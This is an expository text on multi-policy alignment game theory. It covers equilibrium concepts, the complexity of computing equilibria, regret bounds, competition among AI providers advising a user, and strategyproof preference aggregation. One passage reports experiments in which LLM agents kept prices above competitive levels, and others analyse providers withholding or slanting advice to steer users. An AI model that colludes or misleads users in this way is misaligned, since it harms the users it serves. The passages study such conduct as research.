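Let z(y) be the probability that the policies produce the responses y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and let y₋ᵢ be the responses of every policy except i. Suppose a shared signal selects y according to z, and each policy i sees only its own part, yᵢ.

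- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always write some response t. That is, Σ z(y) · [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(t, y₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every i and t, summing over all y.
- In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by switching after it sees its recommendation. The same inequality must hold for each recommended response r separately, summing only over the combinations with yᵢ = r.
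- A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the policies draw their responses independently, so the signal carries no information.

Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. The example has distributions that separate all three.

| How the policies choose | Points | Best fixed response, chosen in advance | Best switch after seeing the recommendation |
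|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a, b and c equally likely | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The signal picks one of the six pairs of different responses, all equally likely | 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The signal picks a pair that policy 1 wins 75% of the time, and otherwise a pair that policy 2 wins | 1.75, 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 for policy 2 |

The first row is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The policies in it write the same response a third of the time, so both groups lose points. The signal in the second row prevents this, and neither policy gains by deviating from it. The third row is only a coarse correlated equilibrium. When policy 2's signal is b, policy 1 is probably writing a, so policy 2 would do better with c. Following the signal is still better for policy 2 than committing to c for every prompt.

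A correlated equilibrium requires the signal at deployment as well as in training. Suppose two policies each score 1 when they write the same response and 0 otherwise, and a signal makes both write x 70 per cent of the time and both write y the rest of the time. Without the signal, each would independently write x 70 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium because either policy would do better by always writing x.

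### Finding a Nash equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that finding one is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is the class of search problems that we can translate into finding a dead end in an enormous network of one-way roads. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and we start at a junction with a road out but none in. If we keep driving, we can never return to a junction we have already passed, so we must eventually reach a dead end, which is the solution. Each step is easy to compute, but the route may pass through exponentially many junctions. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

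*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why finding a Nash equilibrium is not classed as NP-complete, as most hard problems in computer science are. NP concerns yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

The first hardness proofs needed four players, and later ones needed three. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that this left the two-player case open. Daskalakis and colleagues had conjectured that it had a fast algorithm, but Chen and Deng proved within months that it is also PPAD-complete. With general payoffs, the problem is therefore hard even for two policies.

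An approximate equilibrium is easier to compute only if the permitted error is fairly large. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), explain that the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete if ε shrinks as an inverse power of the number of responses, m. For a fixed ε, an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows roughly as m raised to the power log m. Under suitable assumptions, no algorithm can do much better when ε is a small constant.

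### What a third player adds to the difficulty

In a game between two policies, once we know which responses each policy uses, we can find their probabilities by solving linear equations. If the payoffs are rational numbers, some equilibrium has rational probabilities too. With three policies, a response's expected payoff depends on products of the two opponents' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear.

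Equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, even in the beat-all game with a shared population. In the symmetric three-player equilibrium for the 80/20 population, each policy wrote A with probability 2/3. For a 70/30 population, the condition becomes 0.7(1 − p)² = 0.3p², so p = 1/(1 + √(3/7)), an irrational number of about 0.604. That game also has asymmetric equilibria with simple probabilities, but Nash's original paper contains a three-player game in which every equilibrium is irrational.

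*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes FIXP, the complexity class that covers exact solutions of such games. FIXP contains the problems that we can translate into finding a fixed point of a continuous function F, which is a value x with F(x) = x, where F is built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number, a problem that researchers have not been able to show is even in NP.

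An approximate equilibrium may also be far from every exact one. Yannakakis cites three-player games with a set of policies where no player can gain more than a doubly exponentially small amount by changing its own policy, yet these policies are almost as far as possible from every Nash equilibrium. A developer who checks only that no policy has much to gain can't conclude that the policies are close to an equilibrium.

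With three players, constant-sum payoffs no longer make an equilibrium easier to find. Adding a bystander turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. In the game with groups 1 and 2, the bystander would get −3 points when the two responses differ and 0 when they match. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player constant-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one for two players with general payoffs.

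Splitting average win rates into pairwise contests doesn't make an equilibrium easier to compute either, because those contests no longer have a constant sum when the reward sources differ. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) states that approximating an equilibrium of a general pairwise game to within some constant error is PPAD-complete, even if every player has two responses and at most three opponents.

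| Problem | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, constant-sum payoffs | Linear programming | PPAD-hard |
| Exact Nash equilibrium, general payoffs | PPAD-complete | FIXP-complete |
| Nash equilibrium with a very small error | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Linear programming | Linear programming |

The time these algorithms take depends on the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of policies. If n policies each have m possible responses, there are mⁿ combinations. Each combination needs a payoff for every policy, so the table has n · mⁿ entries. The next table uses m = 100.

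| Policies | Full payoff table, n · mⁿ | Payoffs that split into pairs, n(n − 1)m² | One score per source and response, nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 million | 60,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 200,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 900,000 | 1,000 |

A linear program that runs in polynomial time in the size of the full table is impractical for ten policies. But sources that score each response separately need only the last column, and if their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, those scores determine every payoff.

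### What the hardness results don't show about language models

These are worst-case results. The proofs build games whose equilibria carry out an arbitrary calculation, with players' probabilities representing the numbers in a circuit. Games based on people's preferences between answers may look nothing like these. The standard two-player algorithm, Lemke–Howson, takes exponential time on some games but, according to Daskalakis and colleagues, appears to be efficient in practice. Nobody has proved that there are no fast algorithms for PPAD problems, though most researchers expect that none exist.

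When each source is a reward model that scores responses one at a time, every policy has a dominant strategy, and the hardness results don't apply to the unpenalised game. The remaining problem is the usual one of training a network to write high-scoring responses.

But training can fail even when the game is easy, because a neural network can't adjust each response's probability separately. A failed training run is therefore only weak evidence that the game is hard.

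### Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium

Policies can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium by no-regret learning, without anyone writing down the payoff table. A training history of T rounds defines a joint distribution in which every policy answers as it did in the same randomly chosen round. The most any policy could gain by committing to a fixed response equals the largest regret among the policies divided by T.

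Against arbitrary opponents, regret must grow like √(T log m) in the worst case. Players in a game can do better because their opponents also learn gradually, so one round's payoffs help to predict the next. Optimistic Hedge uses the update

πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πᵢ,ₜ(y) · exp(η(2uᵢ,ₜ(y) − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁(y))),

where uᵢ,ₜ(y) is the payoff y would have earned in round t. Over the whole history, the latest payoff counts twice, the second time as a forecast of the next one.

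The best proven bound on this method's regret grew like T^(1/4) in 2015 and like log⁴T in 2021. In September 2026, *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) reduced it to √n · log m · log T. That month, Ha (2026) proved in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that a small enough constant learning rate keeps regret below a limit that doesn't depend on T. The gap to a coarse correlated equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof doesn't show how the limit depends on the numbers of players and responses.

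Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) answered that question in November in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, with different results for two and three players. For two players, a learning rate proportional to 1/m keeps regret below a constant times m log m, however long play continues. For three players, for every learning rate up to a fixed constant, there is a game in which a player's regret eventually reaches 2^(cm), where c > 0 is a constant. If three players use the two-player learning rate and have enough responses to choose from, regret in some games grows in proportion to T, so average play never approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

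With two players, player 1's payoffs change only when player 2 changes its policy. Player 2's policy changes depend on its own payoffs, which depend on player 1's earlier changes. If player 1's policy settles, player 2's does too. With a third player, this may not happen, because players 2 and 3 can keep responding to each other's changes.

In the lower-bound game, players 1 and 2 drive each other through a four-round cycle, and player 3 responds to it. One set of player 3's responses is good in the first round, bad in the third and neutral in the other two. Optimistic Hedge shifts towards that set after its good round and still favours it when it turns bad, so player 3 loses a little in every cycle. A small learning rate η produces only slow oscillations, so Dagan and colleagues speed them up with a chain of eight-response blocks, where each block oscillates twice as fast as the one before.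 The number of blocks grows with log(1/η), so the loss requires many responses or a fairly large learning rate.

This failure is less serious for a developer who knows the number of rounds in advance. With a learning rate proportional to 1/(√n · log T), the logarithmic bound still holds for any number of players. But its proved constant is so large that, with three policies and 100 responses, the bound gives no useful guarantee until about a million rounds. Ordinary Hedge, which doesn't predict the next payoff, guarantees a gap of about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds.

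Other methods from 2026 keep regret independent of T and polynomial in the size of the game. One of them, HOOD, has a bound proportional to n³ · log²m, but Ha notes that it must solve a smaller optimisation problem at every step.

All these rates assume that each player observes the expected payoff of every response in every round, which is impossible for a language model. Conversations with many turns are harder still. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) studies games with no fixed end in which players discount future payoffs. If each player's rule may depend only on the current state, approximating even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in some three-player zero-sum games.

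### When a KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique

A strong KL penalty removes much of the difficulty by limiting how far each policy can react to the others. Against fixed opponents, the best reply of policy i is

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(Qᵢ(y)/τ),

where Qᵢ(y) is the average payoff of y against the opponents' current policies. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and split into pairwise contests, and that every opponent moves at most a share δ of its probability to other responses. Then each Qᵢ(y) changes by at most δ. Differentiating the formula shows that the best reply moves at most δ/(2τ) of its own probability.

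If τ is greater than 1/2, the best replies therefore change less in each round than in the one before. A function that shrinks distances in this way is a contraction. Yannakakis explains that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and that applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point. So the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and at τ = 1 the distance to it at least halves every round. For average win rates, the condition is τ > 1/2 for any number of policies. If payoffs depend on all the responses jointly, as in the beat-all game, the same argument requires τ > (n − 1)/2.

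The threshold of 1/2 can't be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose two policies each choose between the same two responses, and each gets a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. When τ is at least 1/2, the only equilibrium is for each policy to write both responses equally often. At τ = 0.25 there are two more equilibria, one in which both policies write the first response 98 per cent of the time and one in which both write the second that often. Which equilibrium training reaches depends on where it starts.

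A penalty strong enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium may leave the model close to its starting point. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ = 1/2, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. At τ = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million. Particular games can have a unique equilibrium under a much weaker penalty than the guarantee requires.

### Three reward models and three policies

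Wu and colleagues tested a heterogeneous version of MNPO that trains three policies as players, each with its own reward model (ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 or Athene-RM). In every round, policy i generates pairs of responses and reward model i picks the better response in each pair. The loss compares policy i with the other players' current policies, whereas the shared-preference version used past checkpoints. The two-policy scores below are averages over the possible partners, and GPT-5-mini judged all the results except those for maths and coding.

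| Reward model | AlpacaEval, two policies | AlpacaEval, three policies | Gain | Arena-Hard, three policies | MT-Bench, three policies | Maths and coding, three policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55.43 | 57.63 | 2.20 | 50.93 | 7.52 | 48.68 |
| Skywork | 54.25 | 56.01 | 1.76 | 50.34 | 7.40 | 47.86 |
| Athene | 55.71 | 59.64 | 3.93 | 51.17 | 7.07 | 47.08 |

On AlpacaEval, all three two-policy versions scored below INPO, which reached 56.09 with a single reward model. With three policies, two of the versions beat INPO. On Arena-Hard, all three scored below shared-preference MNPO, which reached 52.26.

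Because the reward sources differ, the method has no convergence guarantee, and Wu and colleagues suggest coarse correlated equilibrium as a goal for future theory. They define a gap for each player, the most it could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. However, the experiments report benchmark scores instead, which can't show whether the policies are near an equilibrium.

The loss gives a reason to doubt it. As with past checkpoints, the opponents act only as extra reference policies. Suppose each policy can follow the update exactly, gives the other players equal weight, and gets the same push gᵢ from its own reward model in every round, where gᵢ is a change in log-probabilities. After three rounds, the total changes for policy 1 are:

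- with two policies, 2g₁ + g₂
- with three policies, 1.5g₁ + 0.75g₂ + 0.75g₃

The three-policy result is the same as training each policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, with half the weight on its own reward model and a quarter on each of the others. In the game itself, each policy would specialise in the response its own reward model scores highest, but the update trains every policy on the judgements of all the reward models.

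The gains could come from the reward models making different mistakes, since a policy that has to score well on three of them has fewer errors to exploit than one that has to score well on two. The experiment changes the number of policies and the number of reward models together, so it can't separate their effects. A single policy trained on a weighted sum of the three rewards would be the natural comparison. The three reward models are also all meant to measure general answer quality, so they are a mild test of conflicting preferences.

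### Choosing a policy to deploy

A developer who has trained three policies still needs a way to decide which one answers a user's prompt. The Athene policy scored highest on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lowest on MT-Bench and on maths and coding, where the ArmoRM policy led. If the developer picks the policy with the best benchmark score, the choice depends on the benchmark's judge, which was not one of the reward sources. Sending each user to their group's policy avoids choosing a single policy, but then the groups don't need a common policy, and the developer could have trained the three separately.

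Drawing one of the policies at random for each prompt treats the sources equally, but it can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a choice that is best whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if they all make it than if none of them do. In the running example, suppose each source's payoff is its expected score for the response users see, which is its average score across the three policies' responses. If all three policies write d, every source gets 0.55. But switching policy 1 from d to a raises source 1's payoff by (1 − 0.55)/3 = 0.15, whatever the other policies write. Policies 2 and 3 have the same incentive to write b and c. In equilibrium every source gets 0.533, less than if all three policies wrote d.

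The loss here is small only because d is barely better than the lottery. If every source scored d at 0.9, each policy would still gain by writing what its own source scores highest, and every source would still get 0.533.

A game between policies can look like a dilemma in win rates even when the sources face none. Suppose two sources compare responses with Bradley–Terry noise, and both score response s at 5. Source 1 scores v at 4.5 and w at 0, while source 2 scores v at 0 and w at 4.5. Writing s is dominant for both policies, so each wins 50 per cent of the time. If policy 1 wrote v and policy 2 wrote w, each would win 98.9 per cent of the time according to its own source, but that source would score its response at 4.5 instead of 5. The policies would win more often only because their opponents wrote worse answers. An outcome that looks inefficient in win rates may therefore be the one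 both sources prefer.

A single developer has little reason to accept an inefficient equilibrium. An equilibrium describes what happens when nobody can enforce an agreement, as when separate companies train the policies. A developer who controls all three policies can have them write d, which maximin and Nash bargaining also select.

Equilibria can also be unfair, and there may be several. Suppose policies 1 and 2 answer the same user, and both sources get 0 unless the responses match, because contradictory answers are worthless. Then both policies writing the same response is an equilibrium, for any response in the running example. If both write a, the sources get 1 and 0. If both write b, they get 0.6 and 1. If both write d, they get 0.55 each, which is worse for both than b. The equilibrium condition alone doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs.

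Finding a fair or efficient equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) explains that many questions about whether an equilibrium with a given property exists are NP-complete for two players. With three players, many become ∃ℝ-complete, meaning they are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a required payoff is ∃ℝ-complete, even for three-player zero-sum games. It proves the same for deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a required total payoff in three-player games with general payoffs.

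## Several differently aligned AI systems serving one user

When separate companies train their own models, no single developer can impose a compromise. But a person can consult several models or switch between them, so a provider that withholds useful information may lose influence to a rival. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* when this competition serves the user as well as a perfectly aligned model would, even though no provider fully shares the user's goals.

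### Who knows what, and who moves first

The user must choose an action a, whose value depends on a state of the world y that nobody observes directly. For a doctor, a might be a drug and y the patient's illness. The user has some evidence about y, and the providers all have the same additional evidence. The user's utility is u(a, y) and provider i's is Uᵢ(a, y), both between 0 and 1. A provider's utility depends on the user's action whether or not the user consults that provider.

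The game has three stages:

1. All providers commit at the same time to a conversation rule, which fixes how their model replies to any conversation, given its evidence. Deploying a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models and how to act on the answers.
3. The evidence arrives. The user talks to each model privately for a limited number of rounds, then acts.

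We look for Nash equilibria among the providers, given how the user will respond. Economists call this kind of game Bayesian persuasion. Because the user knows each provider's rule for choosing messages, they can work out what a message implies even when the provider chose the rule to steer them.

### The weighted-combination condition

The guarantees require nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to one, and a constant c, such that

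|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state y.

These weights only have to exist; nobody has to choose or know them, unlike the weights a designer puts on rewards. Since a weight can be zero, adding a provider never increases the smallest possible ε, whatever that provider wants.

Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely illnesses, and a different drug treats each. Provider 1 sells drug 1, and so on. A provider's payoff is the user's utility, plus 0.2 if the user prescribes its drug or minus 0.1 if the user prescribes a competitor's.

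| | Right drug | Wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Provider that sells the drug | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Each of the other two providers | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Every provider would rather see its own drug prescribed wrongly than a competitor's prescribed correctly. But the bonus and the two penalties cancel when the three payoffs are averaged, so the average always equals the user's utility and ε is zero.

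Suppose a user with no information prescribes drug 1. If provider 1 were alone, it would reveal nothing, and the user would average 0.567. If all three providers stay silent, provider 1 averages 0.767 and the others 0.467 each. Provider 2 can do better by revealing the illness, which gives the user and every provider an average of 0.7, and provider 1 can't prevent this. In any outcome where the user gets less than 0.7, the providers' average payoff is also below 0.7, so at least one of them would gain by revealing the illness. No such outcome is therefore an equilibrium.

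### Guarantees for different users

For a fully strategic user, Collina and colleagues assume that one provider could lead the user to the best action supported by their combined evidence. This assumption holds if a model can pass on everything it knows. Under it, the user's utility in every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. The error ε counts twice because the proof compares the user's utility with the weighted combination both in equilibrium and after a provider switches to telling the truth.

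A second theorem covers a user who is less than fully rational. In each round, this user honestly reports how good every action now looks, and finally picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ · estimated utility). The theorem assumes that the user's evidence and the providers' are substitutes, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Compared with someone who has all the evidence and acts perfectly on it, the user loses at most 2ε, plus log(m)/λ for the randomness in choosing among m actions, plus an error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three actions, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 from random choice and 0.2 from an unfinished conversation only after more than 10²³ rounds.

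The guarantee that needs the fewest assumptions applies to a user who tries every model and then relies only on the best one. Without any assumption about the evidence, this user gets at least what an aligned model could provide in a conversation of the same length, minus 2ε. If any provider offered the aligned rule, the user would choose that model and ignore the rest, so the result would be the same whichever provider offered it.

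All three results depend on the providers responding to each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets the judge's payoff after a conviction and nothing after an acquittal, while the defence lawyer gets the judge's payoff after an acquittal and nothing after a conviction, so their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each plans as though they were the only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone. If the advisers instead respond to each other, the judge gets 2 in equilibrium.

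### Tests of the condition and of the equilibria

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with a prompt representing the user and then with 100 rewordings representing the providers. On scenarios not used for fitting, the best combination of providers with weights adding up to one had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. For film ratings, with average human ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was about 71 per cent. They also compared survey answers from individual Americans with those of nine language models, and a weighted combination of models again matched the human answers more closely than any single model.

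These tests measure average error, but the condition limits the error for every action and state. A combination that matches the user well on most questions can still have a large ε because of a large error on one. The ethics test is also easy, since the same model plays both the user and the providers.

A separate simulation computed equilibria for a user who picks one model, using three small tables of utilities with up to five or six providers. The user's utility never fell below the predicted bound and sometimes equalled it. Adding a second provider usually made the user clearly better off. The simulated providers searched directly for their best rule, so the results don't show whether companies training language models would reach these equilibria.

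### Biases that all providers share

One argument for the condition is that developers may all aim at the user's utility but err in different ways. If their errors are independent and average zero, a plain average of enough models comes close to the user's utility. With ten actions and ten states, 415 providers are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. But in the film test, the plain average did worse than the best single model, which suggests that the models shared some errors.

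Averaging the advice of several models can't remove a bias they share. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need an operation, the user gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, and every provider gets 1 whenever the user operates. Without advice, the user never operates and is right 60 per cent of the time. One model can recommend the operation for everyone who needs it and for two-thirds of those who don't. Its recommendation is right half the time, which is just enough for the user to follow it. The user now operates on 80 per cent of patients but is still right only 60 per cent of the time. If the other providers give no advice, this is an equilibrium, because no information could make the user operate more often. Adding a hundred providers with the same bias would not remove this equilibrium. In another equilibrium, two or more models reveal everything, but competition does not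 guarantee that outcome.

Providers who share a bias can thus do as much harm as a single provider. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single biased provider advising a user who has to answer n yes-or-no questions. The provider wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the correct answers are independent, the provider's best strategy leaves the user no better off than without advice. If they are correlated, the user may gain, but gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as without advice.

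### Several users, and collusion between providers

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different goals. The guarantee still holds if providers can give each user a different AI model. It also requires each provider's utility to be a sum of separate parts, one per user, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer all users the same AI model.

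In a version of their example, two users must each name the right one of 20 equally likely answers. A user gets 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a mistake. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 declines, and provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. With shared models, both providers reveal nothing, both users decline, and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only 1/3. With personalised models, provider 1 gains by telling only user 1, and provider 2 gains by telling only user 2. Both users then get 1, and each provider gets 1/3.

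Both providers would prefer silence, so they face a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the users. They could collude to escape it, each agreeing not to inform the user it wants to help. In the drug example, by contrast, no agreement could give all three providers more than 0.7, because their average payoff equals the user's utility. Collusion is therefore a greater danger when providers can trade one user's interests against another's.

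Evidence on whether language models collude comes mainly from simulated markets where they set prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profits were substantially above the competitive level in all 20 runs with Claude and 18 of 20 with Gemini, but in only 10 of 20 with DeepSeek and 6 of 20 with GPT. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairing a large model with a small one did not prevent collusion, because the small one could follow the large one's prices. The agents did respond to a simple instruction not to collude. Because giving slanted advice is a different task from setting prices, these results show only that some models can keep holding back from competition without an explicit agreement.

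A stronger condition protects users of shared models. If each provider's utility is within ε of a weighted combination of the users' utilities, and each model can reveal all its information, a user loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives that user. In tests on survey data with political groups as the users, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and above 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an ε of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.7. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ sharply. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest group to match with a combination of models.

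### Users who cannot check what they hear

These theorems assume that the user knows every conversation rule and draws the right conclusion from every message, but real users see only the models' answers. If each model in the drug example always names the illness its own drug treats, a user who can't tell which models are reliable learns nothing from three confident, conflicting claims. A trial period helps only if the user later finds out which drug was right. Agreement between models can also mislead users. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites earlier research showing that having several advisers creates pressure to follow the majority even when it is wrong.

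*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) reports a laboratory study with human participants in which adding a second sender gave the receiver more information and higher payoffs, but did not lead to full disclosure. Providers may also fail to find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite proofs that computing even one sender's best response is NP-hard when there are several senders. If models adapt after deployment, providers are no longer committed to a rule, so a promise of honest answers may not be credible.

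### What earlier theory implies for the assumptions

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can increase or reduce disclosure, depending on which signals each sender can use. The drug example assumed that any provider could reveal the illness. If only provider 1 had the test results, the others could not reveal what it withheld. For this reason, the guarantee in Collina and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only what an aligned provider could achieve with the information that all the relevant providers share. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study senders who each observe a different part of the state. They prove that the receiver can make full honesty an equilibrium by committing in advance to a rule for acting on the senders' messages.

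The number of providers matters more if each one only wants to be chosen. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), each sender promotes its own proposal. Senders disclose more as their number grows, but disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity. In the drug example, three providers are enough because each also has a stake in the patient's recovery.

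Two senders with directly opposed interests can be enough to reveal the state to the receiver, but not always. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves, for a basic case with two senders, that every equilibrium reveals the state if and only if a sender's payoff is a nonlinear function of the receiver's belief. If the payoff is linear, its average is the same however much the senders reveal, so neither has a reason to inform the receiver.

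Another favourable assumption is that senders commit simultaneously, whereas companies release models at different times. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) reports Fei Li and Peter Norman's result that senders who act in sequence never produce a more informative equilibrium than senders who act simultaneously. With only two possible states, the sequential outcome is strictly less informative.

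Finally, providers might pay users as well as inform them, for example through discounts. Economists call this common agency, where several principals try to influence one agent's choice. In 1986, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied principals who offer the agent a payment for each possible action. In the equilibria they singled out, the agent takes the action with the highest total value to the principals and the agent combined.

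Suppose the payoffs in the drug example are in thousands of dollars and everyone knows that the patient has illness 2. Drug 2 has a total value of 2.8 and drug 1 has 2.0, so the user prescribes drug 2, which is the right drug. If provider 1's payoffs were ten times as large, the totals would be 8.2 for drug 2 and 8.3 for drug 1, and the user would accept payment to prescribe the wrong drug. The weighted-combination condition would still hold, with a smaller weight on provider 1, but that condition protects the user only when providers compete through information.

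## Sources that misreport their preferences

The rules described so far for combining preferences assume that sources report their preferences honestly. But a source that knows the rule may get a policy it prefers by misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if, whatever the other sources report, an honest report gives a source at least as much expected reward, measured by its true preferences, as any other report would.

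### Averages and medians

Suppose three sources rate a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to its own rating. Their honest ratings are 3, 5 and 6, which average 4.67. If the third source reports 10 instead of 6, the average becomes 6, the score it wanted. The first source can then report 0, which brings the average down to 5. Two of the three ratings are now false, and the sources appear to disagree much more than they do.

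The median of the honest ratings is 5. The third source can't raise it by reporting more than 6, because its rating is already above the median, and reporting less than 5 would only lower the median. The first source can't gain either, for the same reason in reverse, and the second source's rating is already the median. The argument works for any odd number of sources. With an even number, people usually take the midpoint of the two middle ratings, which a source can manipulate. If two sources' honest ratings are 4 and 6, the first can report 2 and move the midpoint from 5 to 4. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that adding a fixed, fictitious rating removes the incentive to misreport.

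The protection weakens when sources disagree about several things at once. One extension of the median to many dimensions is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains that each source pulls this point towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is. A minority therefore can't move it to any point they choose, whereas a single source can do that to an average if reports have no limits. But a source can still gain by misreporting to change the direction of its pull. In the paper's simplest example, with three sources in two dimensions, lying brings the result about 13 per cent closer to what the liar wants. In other cases the gain can be arbitrarily large, though only if the liar's ideal point is in a very particular place.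 The paper also proves that when there are many sources and their reports come from one smooth distribution, the gain has a limit that depends on the distribution.

Another extension takes the median separately in each dimension. This is strategyproof if each source judges results by their distance from its ideal, but groups can still gain by misreporting together. Suppose a policy has three adjustable features, and the sources' ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from every ideal. If sources 1 and 2 both report (½, ½, 0), that becomes the median, and each is 0.71 from its ideal. With a single dimension, no group can benefit all its members by misreporting.

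### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The median is strategyproof on a single scale because, on either side of its ideal score, each source prefers a closer score to a more distant one. Suppose instead that sources may have any ranking, and that a rule takes a ranking from each source and picks one response without using chance. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if at least three responses can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed source always gets its favourite among the responses that can win. Like Arrow's theorem, this result applies even with two sources. With only two responses, majority vote is strategyproof.

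In the running example, a source can easily gain by misreporting its preferences. Source 1's true scores for a, b, c and d are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.55. Suppose it swaps its scores for a and b, so that b appears to be its favourite, while the other sources report truthfully. The table gives source 1's true reward before and after the swap, without a KL penalty and with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Honest result | Source 1 gets | Result after the swap | Source 1 gets |
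|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | d | 0.55 | b | 0.60 |
| Borda | a, b and c tie | 0.53 | b | 0.60 |
| Maximal lottery | a, b or c, equally likely | 0.53 | b | 0.60 |
| Highest median score | a, b and c tie | 0.53 | b | 0.60 |
| Maximin | d | 0.55 | d | 0.55 |
| Random dictatorship | a, b or c, equally likely | 0.53 | b 67%, c 33% | 0.40 |

The swap turns b into a Condorcet winner, so it succeeds against both Nash learning and a pooled reward model. Maximin is vulnerable to a different lie. If source 1 claims that every response except a is worth nothing to it, it appears badly off, so the maximin policy produces response a 46 per cent of the time, b 35 per cent and c 19 per cent. Source 1's true reward rises from 0.55 to 0.67, while the other two sources' true rewards fall to 0.46.

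An and Du note that the Borda rule implicit in a pooled reward model gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and suggest rules that are harder to manipulate, such as ones that always pick a Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery is such a rule, but source 1 can still manipulate it.

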